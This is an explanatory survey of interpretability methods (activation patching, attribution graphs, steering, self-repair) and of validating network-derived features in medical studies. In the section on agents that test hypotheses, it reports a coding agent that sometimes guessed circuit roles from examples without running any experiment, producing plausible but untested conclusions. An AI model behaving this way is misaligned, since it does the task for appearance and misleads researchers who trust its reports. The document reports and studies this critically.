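To ablate a component, such as an attention head or a feature, a researcher runs the model on an input and overwrites the component's activity with a neutral value. The later layers then compute from that value, and the researcher measures how the output changes. The neutral value is usually zero or the component's average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly better, because zero has no special meaning for most components.

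Ablation removes everything the component carries. A language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and its activity along the way reflects that the sentence is English, that it concerns a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. If ablating a component destroys the answer, the loss of any of these may be the reason. Activation patching changes only one of them, by using activity from a second prompt that differs in one respect:

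1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal activity.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one component's activity with the saved activity.
3. Compare the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" with those from the two unpatched runs.
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

This locates the parts that handle the landmark. Patching from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt would instead locate the parts that handle the language.

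A common measure of the result, which *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) also uses, is the change in the logit difference between the two answers. Let D be the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". With made-up numbers, suppose D is 4 on the Colosseum prompt and −6 on the Louvre prompt. The researcher copies one layer's activity from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run, and D rises from −6 to 2. The patching score is

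(2 − (−6)) / (4 − (−6)) = 8/10 = 0.8

so the patch restores 80% of the difference. Researchers call this direction denoising, and it tests whether the activity is sufficient to bring the answer back. The opposite direction, noising, puts the Louvre activity into the Colosseum run and tests whether the original activity is necessary. If D falls only from 4 to 3, the loss is 10%.

One layer can produce both results if another part of the model can also supply the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the asymmetry with two simple circuits, similar to the pairs of DNA motifs in earlier examples. In the first, either of two components is enough, so denoising one restores the answer but noising one does nothing. In the second, the model needs both components, so noising either one breaks the answer but denoising only one does nothing. A researcher who patches in only one direction may therefore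 miss half of a mechanism.

The score also depends on whether it is calculated from logit differences or probabilities. Suppose another patch raises D from −6 to −1, which is half of the full difference. If "Rome" and "Paris" were the only possible answers, the probability of "Rome" would rise from 0.002 to 0.27, out of a possible 0.98, and the score calculated from probabilities would be only 0.27. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports a discrepancy between the two measures in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. A ratio measuring how strongly the effects concentrated on the last part of the subject's name was 4.33 with probabilities but 1.22 with logit differences.

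Steering adds a multiple of some direction d, for instance the direction of a feature, to a layer's activity h:

h ← h + αd

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses it. Steering shows what the model does when a concept is stronger or weaker than the input would make it, but not necessarily what the concept normally does. Almost any direction will change the output if α is large enough, so steering results should be reported with the value of α used.

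### An attribution graph as a hypothesis

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might identify the state as Texas and then retrieve the capital, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence. The output is the same either way, so Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the intermediate step inside the model.

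Their method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail, starts by building a more readable copy of part of the model. Between its attention layers, a transformer has MLP layers, which process the information at each position separately. The researchers trained a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the output of the MLP layers using 30 million features, only a few hundred of which are active at any position. For one prompt, they then calculated the direct contribution of each active feature s to each later feature t:

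contribution of s to t = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activity of s and wₛₜ is the strength of the connection. These contributions add up exactly because the researchers hold the attention weights fixed and include "error nodes" for whatever the features don't reproduce. The result is an attribution graph, with features as points and contributions as arrows. The researchers then remove the weakest points and arrows, and group features with similar meanings by hand.

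In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which promote "say Austin". A second path runs from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". The "Dallas" features also connect directly to "Austin", bypassing the "Texas" features.

The graph describes the copy, so Lindsey and colleagues treated it as a hypothesis about the original model. After naming and grouping the features, they suppressed one group at a time in the original by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activity, and measured how the other groups' activity and the answer changed.

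| Change | Prediction from the graph | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" does not | As predicted; the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, "Texas" does not | As predicted |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The answer is no longer a capital | The model continues with something other than a capital |
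| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The answer is Sacramento | "Sacramento" |

For the last test, the researchers took the "California" features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". This test is the most convincing of the four because general damage to the model could explain why it stopped answering "Austin", but would be unlikely to explain why it answered "Sacramento". Some other replacements, which used places that are not US states, worked only when the researchers injected the new features more strongly. The researchers suggest that such features fit less naturally into the circuit.

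Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does. Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic. Their intervention holds the activity in earlier layers at its changed values, so effects on features there are bound to match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

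Ameisen and colleagues add that the tests were coarse. They usually changed whole groups of features, checked only whether the effects went in the right direction, and chose the layer where the intervention worked best. In a broader comparison, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. When they made the same change in the copy and in the original, the two responded similarly one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, so an arrow between nearby layers deserves more trust than a long chain of arrows.

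The method also doesn't show why the model attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. According to the graph, the model answered "B" because of a feature that is active on text following "(b)". This is accurate but doesn't explain how the model selected 1945, because it did so through attention.

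Researchers at several other organisations have since worked with Anthropic to replicate and extend the method, as Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe on the interpretability site Neuronpedia. Using the model's own neurons is one way to rely less on a copy. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with learned features. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

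### From information in the model to the role of a part

Hu and colleagues separate four claims that researchers easily run together. The Dallas prompt can illustrate all of them.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Dallas example |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Someone can read it from the activity | A probe identifies the state as Texas |
| The model uses the information | Changing it changes later activity or the output | Swapping in California gives "Sacramento" |
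| A component matters | Disabling it changes the behaviour | Suppressing "capital" weakens "say Austin" |
| The component plays a certain role | Effects appear where the role predicts them, and not elsewhere | Suppressing "capital" weakens "say a capital" but not "Texas" |

A model's explanation can look sensible without describing how the model reaches its answer. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán, 2026) describes a network that recognises pain in sheep. The network processes each part of a sheep's face and attends to descriptions from a clinical pain scale, such as "ears rotated backward". The attention maps and the explanations produced from them looked sensible. But deleting a whole description changed the output logit by only about 0.0001, so the network was getting its answer from the image with almost no use of the descriptions.

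Evidence that a component matters doesn't establish what it does. Suppressing "Dallas", "capital" or "say a capital" lowers the logit for "Austin", so a researcher who measured only that logit couldn't tell whether each one identifies the state, registers what kind of answer the question asks for, or prepares the output. The answers the model gives instead help distinguish these roles. Suppressing "Dallas" makes the model name another state's capital, while suppressing "say a capital" stops it from naming a capital at all.

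Heimersheim and Nanda describe a harder case. Suppose ablating either component A or component B weakens the answer, and B receives input from A. B may pass A's signal on to the output, or A may reach the output directly while B only amplifies the signal. Patching whole components can't distinguish these explanations, but path patching can, because it changes A's signal only in the input to one chosen later component. If changing the direct path from A to the output has an effect, A's signal does not reach the output only through B.

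A component can even be essential to a model without having the role its name suggests. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán rebuilt their network so that it could judge pain only from scores for the clinical signs. When they trained these scores on labels for each part of the face, the scores identified the signs with an accuracy of 0.801. Without those labels, the accuracy fell to 0.109 and the scores no longer stood for the signs they were named after, but the network's pain ratings were as good as before.

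Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define planning by its causal effects. Other researchers had inferred that language models plan ahead because probes could predict their later words. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe could also predict the later output of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which needs no plan. Under their definition, a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes it both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it.

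They tested this with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" before producing "accountant". They used five models from the open Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Only the largest reliably chose "an" when it should, while the two smallest always chose "a". The researchers found features for "accountant" that were already active before the article. Setting such features to zero made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the model had got it wrong. Boosting random features didn't help. The effects on "a" were close to zero, perhaps because "a" is the model's default.

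The "accountant" feature might raise the logit for "an" directly, which would hardly count as planning. To check, Hanna and Ameisen froze all other features and repeated the interventions. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the feature now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore went through intermediate features that select the article, as their hypothesis requires.

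They found much less planning over longer distances. Lindsey and colleagues had seen Claude activate features for "rabbit" before starting the second line of a rhyming couplet, and changing those features changed the line. Lindsey's team found such features in about half the poems they examined. The Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. The mechanism in Claude may be real but not common to language models.

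### How interventions mislead, and what to do about it

An intervention, like an artificial baseline, can put the model into a state it never entered during training. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents software for studying models that score other models' answers, warns that ablating to zero always carries this risk. The damage is easy to see in image generators. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes attempts to overcome such a model's tendency to give an object a particular colour. Interventions on features chosen from an attribution graph succeeded more often, and destroyed the object less often, than interventions on features chosen because they were active together. On one model, however, interventions on the graph-chosen features still destroyed a third of the objects.

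The usual remedy is to patch in activity from a real run on a similar prompt instead of zeros. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because activity from two runs can form a combination that neither would produce. Researchers can also make random changes of the same size, as Hanna and Ameisen did in part, and check that the intervention doesn't damage abilities unrelated to the hypothesis.

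Later components can also compensate for an ablated one, which researchers call self-repair. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 relies on certain attention heads to produce "Mary". When researchers ablate those heads, backup heads that normally contribute little contribute more. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that these backups make up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, ablating a head that contributes 3 to the logit would lower the logit by only 0.9, and the head would look less important than it is.

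To measure the head's full contribution, a researcher can freeze the later components at their original activity before ablating it. Ablating the head together with its backups shows how much the behaviour depends on the whole group. Multiplying the observed effect by a standard correction won't work because, as Hu and colleagues note, the amount of self-repair varies between inputs.

Patching along a single direction can produce an effect through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues described this illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024). A small invented example shows how it arises. A layer has three activities, and the output is

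y = h₁ + 2h₃

The first activity, h₁, represents a fact and affects the output, y. The second, h₂, also varies with the fact, but nothing later in the model uses it. The third, h₃, could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. When the fact is present, the layer's activity is (1, 1, 0) and y is 1. When the fact is absent, the activity is (0, 0, 0) and y is 0.

Now a researcher patches the second run with the first along the direction that combines h₂ and h₃ equally. The difference between the runs is (1, 1, 0), and its part along that direction is (0, ½, ½). This becomes the patched activity, so y = 0 + 2 × ½ = 1. The patching score is a perfect 1, although the model uses neither h₂ nor h₃ to convey the fact. The patch has used a difference in h₂, which has no effect on the output, to activate h₃, which is normally inactive.

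The remedy is to isolate the part of the direction that can affect later layers and patch with that part alone. Here that part is h₃, which is 0 in both runs, so the patch changes nothing and the effect disappears. If the researcher had chosen h₁, the effect would have remained.

The best place to change a fact in a model may differ from the place where patching locates it. In 2022, Meng and colleagues traced facts mainly to MLP layers in the middle of a language model, then changed individual facts by editing the weights of one such layer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that the tracing results did not predict which layer would be best to edit. They could often replace a fact by editing a layer where tracing had not located it.

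Both results can be correct because tracing and editing test different things. Tracing identifies activity that carries the fact in a normal run, while an edit succeeds if it adds something that later layers use, wherever the original fact came from. A researcher who wants to know where editing works therefore has to try it at several layers, and a successful edit shouldn't count as proof that the fact was stored there. An informal note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. This finding fits this explanation, though Anthropic asks readers to treat such notes as preliminary.

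### Agents that write and test hypotheses

Checking every component this way takes a long time, so researchers have begun to give the work to language models. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes HyVE, an agent that examines a component, writes a hypothesis about its role, plans an intervention, runs the code and decides whether the result supports the hypothesis. If it doesn't, the agent tries again, up to three times.

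Khan and colleagues tested HyVE on 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, for instance to count tokens or sort a list, so the correct role of each of the 163 components was known. They gave HyVE the list of relevant components, so it had to explain the circuits but not find them. They compared four language models from 2025 and early 2026 as the basis for the agent.

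| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category of role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Correct description of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Quality of the planned test (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

There were five categories of role, and always choosing the most common one would have been right 44% of the time. In the cases people checked by hand, the first three models nearly always wrote hypotheses that followed from their observations, but they had more trouble testing those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but its code failed almost half the time. Claude's code usually ran, but its plans more often left part of the hypothesis untested. For example, one agent proposed that a component detects spam by combining information from earlier words,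 but planned a test that didn't check for the combining.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. It described the tasks as accurately as HyVE did when both used the same model. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in 4 it guessed the answer from the examples without loading the network. An accurate description is therefore not evidence that the agent tested it, so a reader needs to see the experiments as well as the conclusion.

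The last test used a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Claude described 8 of the circuit's 10 components correctly and 2 partly correctly. Gemini got 7 wrong, often because it mistook activity that correlated with the answer for a cause of it.

### When a correlation predicts better than an intervention

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that an explanation can be useful without passing a causal test, and that researchers should also judge it by whether it predicts what a model will do with unfamiliar inputs. The paper shows that an attention pattern can predict this behavior even when interventions suggest the wrong conclusion.

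They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to close an earlier opening one. The training data contained strings like "(())", which satisfy both rules, and strings that satisfy neither, but none like "))((", which satisfies only the counting rule. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on the kinds of strings seen in training, so it was impossible to tell from those answers which rule each model had learned.

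Li and colleagues then looked at the models' attention on the familiar strings. In some models, a head distinguished positions by whether the closing brackets up to that point outnumbered the opening ones. They predicted that a model with such a head would follow the nesting rule on strings like "))((". Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the rule. Of all the models that mostly followed the rule, 68% had such a head.

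Next, they made every head attend equally to all earlier positions, which removed the pattern. If the heads carried out the nesting rule, the models should have followed it less often. That happened in models with one type of head, which always attends to the positions that break the rule. But models with another type, which switches between the two kinds of position depending on how the string ends, followed the rule more often. This second type was more common, and it predicted the rule about as well as the first type did, even though it worked against the rule.

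The intervention substantially changed the answers to unfamiliar strings but lowered accuracy on familiar ones by only 0.6% on average. The two effects correlated only weakly (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. An ablation that has no effect on ordinary inputs is therefore weak evidence that the component never matters.

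These results don't show that the heads cause the nesting rule. Like the marker that predicted an outcome without causing it, the heads predict well only while the association holds. Li and colleagues tested this by splitting the models in two ways. With a random split, the heads identified nesting models with an AUROC of 0.85, but the number of layers and a few other training settings did better, at 0.95. When all models with a certain combination of settings were held out, the settings predicted barely better than chance (0.54), while the heads reached 0.73. The attention pattern thus held information that the settings did not, but it was less reliable for models trained with a new combination of settings.

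A second experiment used 79 language models that turned English statements into questions, again with two rules that agreed on the training data. One attention head predicted which rule a model would apply to new sentences, with an AUROC of 0.76, but ablating it made no measurable difference. Li and colleagues note that they had hundreds of small models and knew the possible rules in advance, which is rarely true of models in use. Such a pattern can still warn that a model may fail on new inputs, even when the cause of the failure is unknown. Changing the model's behaviour requires the causal test, because removing the heads that predicted the nesting rule would often have strengthened that rule.

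## Testing on new patients, new datasets and expert judgement

Experiments inside a network can show how it reaches a prediction, but the pattern it has learned may hold only in its training data. Independent validation checks whether the pattern also holds for new people or samples. It is often the cheapest test beyond the network itself, because hospitals already hold much of the data.

If the pattern reappears in new data, it was probably not an accident of one sample. If researchers can also measure it without the network, and that simple measure still predicts the outcome, they know the pattern itself is predictive. Neither result shows that the pattern causes the outcome, since a marker that only accompanies the cause predicts just as well in each new cohort. How much a successful test rules out depends on how the new data differ from the old.

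| New data | What success makes unlikely | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Other patients at the same hospital | Chance | The hospital's equipment, procedures and mix of patients |
| Patients at another hospital | Chance, and peculiarities of the first hospital | Anything that sets cases apart from controls at both hospitals |
| Experts score the feature without knowing the outcomes | Dependence on the network or on digital images | A confounder that affects both the feature and the outcome |

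### Sex differences in the retina

A neural network can tell a man's eye from a woman's in a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Ophthalmologists can't, so the network must be using something they don't know about. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tried out a procedure on this task. They used explanations of the network only to generate hypotheses, then tested them on new images.

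The researchers developed their network with 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes, a third of them from a Vancouver hospital and the rest from a public collection. It distinguished male from female eyes moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.73 on unseen images from the hospital and 0.66 on those from the collection. They then studied attribution maps, and photographs that an algorithm had altered until the network rated them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and a sharper optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. From these impressions, the researchers wrote 14 hypotheses they could test by measuring eyes without the network, for example that the vessels in male eyes have more branches.

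The attribution maps partly relied on guided backpropagation, which Adebayo and colleagues had found to give the same map even for a network with random weights. The researchers used the maps to form hypotheses for testing, so a misleading map could only lead them to test a wrong hypothesis. The flaw would be serious if the maps were the evidence.

Delavari and colleagues tested the hypotheses on 100 new images from the Vancouver hospital, then tested nine of the hypotheses on another 400 images. By their own figures, a tenth measure also passed the first test, but they did not test it again. The table gives the size of each difference between male and female eyes in standard deviations.

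| Measure | 100 images | 400 images | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Number of vessel nodes | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Vessel coverage, upper quadrant on the temple side | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Brightness around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Area of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Vessel coverage, whole retina | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
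| Radius of the vessel-free zone at the centre | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| Vessel coverage, lower quadrant on the temple side | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |

All nine differences shrank, and their average fell from 0.69 standard deviations to 0.16, as expected, because they had been selected for being large. Anyone who had stopped after the first 100 images would have reported nearly twice as many sex differences and greatly overestimated their size.

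The confirmed differences are also small. If the number of vessel nodes follows a bell curve in both sexes, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations gives an AUROC of 0.58. Two of the five measures were barely significant, with p-values of 0.045 and 0.048 after correction for the number of tests. These values are probably a little too low, because the researchers used a standard t-test, which treats every image as independent. The patient totals imply that the 500 test images came from about 370 people, so many people contributed two.

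They also tested whether people could learn to use the features. Twenty-six ophthalmologists saw pairs of photographs, one male and one female, and picked the male one. They were right 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing, but reached 65.9% after about 15 minutes of instruction and practice. Thirty-one people with no experience of such images improved about as much, from 52.0% to 66.2%. The share of pairs someone gets right is equivalent to an AUROC, so after training, people did about as well as the network did on the public collection. Part of the gain may have come from cues they found themselves, because the practice included 50 pairs with feedback and no comparison group practised without being told about the features.

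The differences may also be specific to the hospital. If men and women tend to go there for different reasons, their eyes could differ in ways that have little to do with sex, and testing on new images from the same hospital would not reveal this problem.

### Fat next to colon tumours

For a feature of colon cancer, researchers repeated the test in another country and without the network. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) had trained a network to predict survival from microscope slides of tumours, using 3,652 cases from Graz, Austria. In two further sets of 1,239 and 738 cases from Graz, it predicted death from the cancer within five years with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.69.

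To explain the risk scores, the researchers cut the slides into small patches and used a different network to sort the patches into 200 groups by appearance. The amounts of each group in a tumour accounted for 73% to 80% of the variation in the risk scores, while standard clinical information such as tumour stage accounted for 18%. The group with the highest average risk score (2.76, against 0.97 for the next group) showed small clusters of abnormal cancer cells next to fat. The amount of this "tumor adipose feature" alone predicted five-year survival with AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.68, almost as well as the whole network.

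The method also picked up at least one feature of the images rather than the tumours. One of the ten groups that best explained the scores consisted of out-of-focus patches, which were associated with lower risk. This may be because most of these patches showed less aggressive tumour, but sorting images by appearance will pick up differences in focus as readily as differences in biology.

In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (2023), by L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, two pathologists in Monza, Italy, learned the feature from example patches. They then examined glass slides from 258 patients under an ordinary microscope, without knowing how long the patients had lived. They recorded whether the feature was absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread. The table shows hazard ratios adjusted for stage.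 A hazard ratio is the death rate in one group divided by the rate in another.

| Comparison | Death from any cause (95% interval) | Death from the cancer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Several places or widespread, against one place or none | 1.55 (1.07–2.25) | 1.86 (0.95–3.62) |
| Widespread, against none | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

The researchers chose the comparison in the first row as their main one before the analysis. It was not statistically significant for death from the cancer, but only 36 patients died of it. Patients whose tumours had the feature in several places had the same overall death rate as patients whose tumours lacked it (a hazard ratio of 1.00), so the chosen cut-off put low-risk and high-risk tumours in the same group. The pathologists agreed in 90% of cases on whether the feature was widespread, which L'Imperio and colleagues consider comparable to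 the agreement on features that pathologists already score.

The pathologists examined glass slides by eye, so the result cannot depend on a digital scanner or on patterns too fine for people to see. Other pathologists had found much the same feature without a neural network. They look for places where tumour cells touch fat cells directly, with no connective tissue or inflammation in between. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* compares the two features and finds "striking similarities". Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, pooled six studies of the human-observed version. In seven cohorts with 5,932 patients, the hazard ratio for death from the cancer was 1.77 (1.55–2.01). All six studies were retrospective, and Reitsam was a lead author of three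 of them.

The association is now well established, but it doesn't show whether the fat affects the cancer. Fat cells might help a tumour spread, or contact with fat might only be a sign of an aggressive tumour, which could both reach the fat and kill the patient. Wulczyn and colleagues tested the simplest version of the second explanation, that the feature only reflects how deep the tumour has grown, and found that the feature still predicted survival among tumours in the same depth category. They could not rule out that obesity or differences in treatment influenced the association. More cohorts of the same kind would mostly make the hazard ratio more precise.

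### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood. Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model from the company Prima Mente, reads these fragments together with their methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that differs between cell types. A classifier built on Pleiades can detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample, but Prima Mente didn't know which signals it used. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) describes how the interpretability company Goodfire worked with Prima Mente to find out.

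The classifier was trained on data from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had an Alzheimer's diagnosis, and the patients and controls were similar in age and sex. Goodfire first trained probes on Pleiades's last layer and found that they could predict both the methylation and the length of a fragment. To see which of these the classifier relied on, Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and scored its features by their gradients. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. This was unexpected because earlier work had linked Alzheimer's to methylation.

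Goodfire then tested whether fragment length could predict the disease without Pleiades. It calculated seven summaries of length, such as the median and the share of unusually short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome, giving 2,478 candidate measures for 81 people. Even if none were related to Alzheimer's, about 124 would differ between patients and controls at the 5% level. *The benefits and pitfalls of machine learning for biomarker discovery* (Ng, Masarone and colleagues, 2023) warns that machine learning easily finds patterns in such data that hold only for one group of patients.

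To narrow the list, Goodfire drew 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept the measures that its selection procedure chose in at least 90 of the resamples. It put the remaining eleven into a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted measures. Resampling removes measures that depend on a few individuals, but it can't remove a chance difference that runs through the whole group, because every resample comes from the same 81 people. The important test therefore used 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA, who differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had made the diagnosis.

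| Information in the simple model | AUROC in the second cohort | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The interval for fragment length lies above 0.5, so the pattern is probably not due to chance in the first sample. But the interval is too wide to show how useful the test is, since a true AUROC of 0.56 would make it nearly useless and 0.95 would make it excellent. If about half of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, the AUROC rests on about 156 pairs of a patient and a control, and each patient belongs to about 13 of them. One unusual blood sample could therefore change the AUROC by up to 0.08, which is more than the 0.06 by which the combined model beat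 fragment length alone.

### Comparing two models on the same people

Fragment length beat methylation by 0.23, but their intervals overlap. Overlap alone doesn't settle whether one is better, because both models classified the same 25 people. The uncertainty of the difference is

SE(difference)² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two AUROCs, and r is their correlation from one sample of people to the next. The published intervals imply standard errors of about 0.10 and 0.13. If r is 0, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.09 to 0.55, so the two could be equally good. If r is 0.7, it runs from about 0.05 to 0.41, and length is better.

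Goodfire gives an interval for each model but none for the differences between models, so their ranking remains uncertain. In a paired comparison, the researcher would draw 25 people at random from the test cohort, allowing repeats, calculate both models' AUROCs on that draw and record the difference. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences would give the missing interval. Testing more people would help even more. Uncertainty falls with the square root of the sample size, so an interval of 0.05 either side of the estimate would take about 400 people.

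The low score for methylation applies only to the summaries the simple model used, such as the average methylation in each region. Pleiades could still be using finer patterns that these summaries miss.

### How a blood sample's history could imitate a disease

Goodfire says that interpretability shows what drives the model's predictions, but not whether those drivers reflect biology or an artefact of data collection. For example, fragment length may predict Alzheimer's "because it tracks real pathology, or because it correlates with confounders".

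Blood handling is an obvious candidate. White blood cells in a tube gradually break down and release long pieces of DNA, while enzymes cut up existing fragments. The measured lengths can therefore depend on how long the tube stood, how warm it was and how the laboratory extracted the DNA. Goodfire reduced such effects by replacing each measurement with its rank among all regions in the same person. The ranks would stay the same if a delay lengthened the fragments equally in every region, but would change if it affected some regions more than others.

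A general difference in handling between the two cohorts could not produce the result, because the AUROC compares patients with controls within the second cohort. Handling would have to differ between patients and controls in both cohorts, and in the same direction. This could happen if patients usually gave blood at a busy clinic and healthy volunteers gave it at a research centre with its own laboratory. Medicines could have a similar effect, since many people with Alzheimer's take drugs that healthy controls don't, wherever they live.

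Goodfire also applied its final classifier to people with Parkinson's disease, and the AUROC was 0.51 (0.41–0.62). This is evidence that the classifier isn't detecting a signal common to all degenerative brain diseases. It doesn't rule out an effect of Alzheimer's drugs, or of how Alzheimer's studies collect blood, because the Parkinson's data may include neither. A laboratory could test whether blood handling affects the classifier by splitting each blood sample, leaving one half to stand for several hours, and comparing the scores of the two halves.

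Nobody seems to have published a replication yet. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* reports that experimental validation is under way and that a publication will follow. The trade publication GEN reports that a clinical study at 15 sites in the United Kingdom is using Pleiades. Good results in that study will not show whether Pleiades works because of fragment length unless the researchers also test the simple measures.

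### When a shortcut works in more than one hospital

With chest X-rays, researchers did trace a network's success to artefacts. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected the disease in X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a network in the same way. Their 408 positive images came mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and their 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore also distinguished positive images from negative ones. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington department where the team worked, calls this "worst-case confounding", because a network can succeed by recognising which dataset an image belongs to.

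The network did well on unseen images from the same sources, but lost half of its predictive performance on images from Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the loss. Simpler models had the same problem, so the network's complexity did not explain it. The gap also remained when the researchers counted only Spanish patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so more visible disease in the positive training images could not fully explain it either.

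To see what the network used, they averaged integrated gradients over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, the shoulders and the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the two sources.

DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images. When they swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image, the log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these swaps affected the negative image more than swapping the letters did, and none affected the positive image more. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they usually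 appeared in positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57. The maps were useful because they correctly identified particular shortcuts the network used, while the drop in Valencia showed only that something was wrong.

Even a good result in Valencia would not have shown that the network relied on signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body, about equally well in new hospitals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of infected patients and 30% of others have front-to-back images at two hospitals. A network that recognises only the direction would have an AUROC of 0.7 × 0.7 + ½ × 0.42 = 0.70 at both hospitals, although it has learned nothing about lungs. The first term is the share of pairs of one infected and one uninfected patient that the network ranks correctly, and the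 second counts each tie as half.

Calculating the AUROC separately for each direction would expose this shortcut, because the AUROC would fall to 0.5 in both groups. But the hospital must have recorded the direction, and the researcher must think to check it. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the network's performance came from signs of the disease, because half of the performance was lost and some shortcuts carried over. This is reasonable, though they did not measure how much the shared shortcuts contributed.

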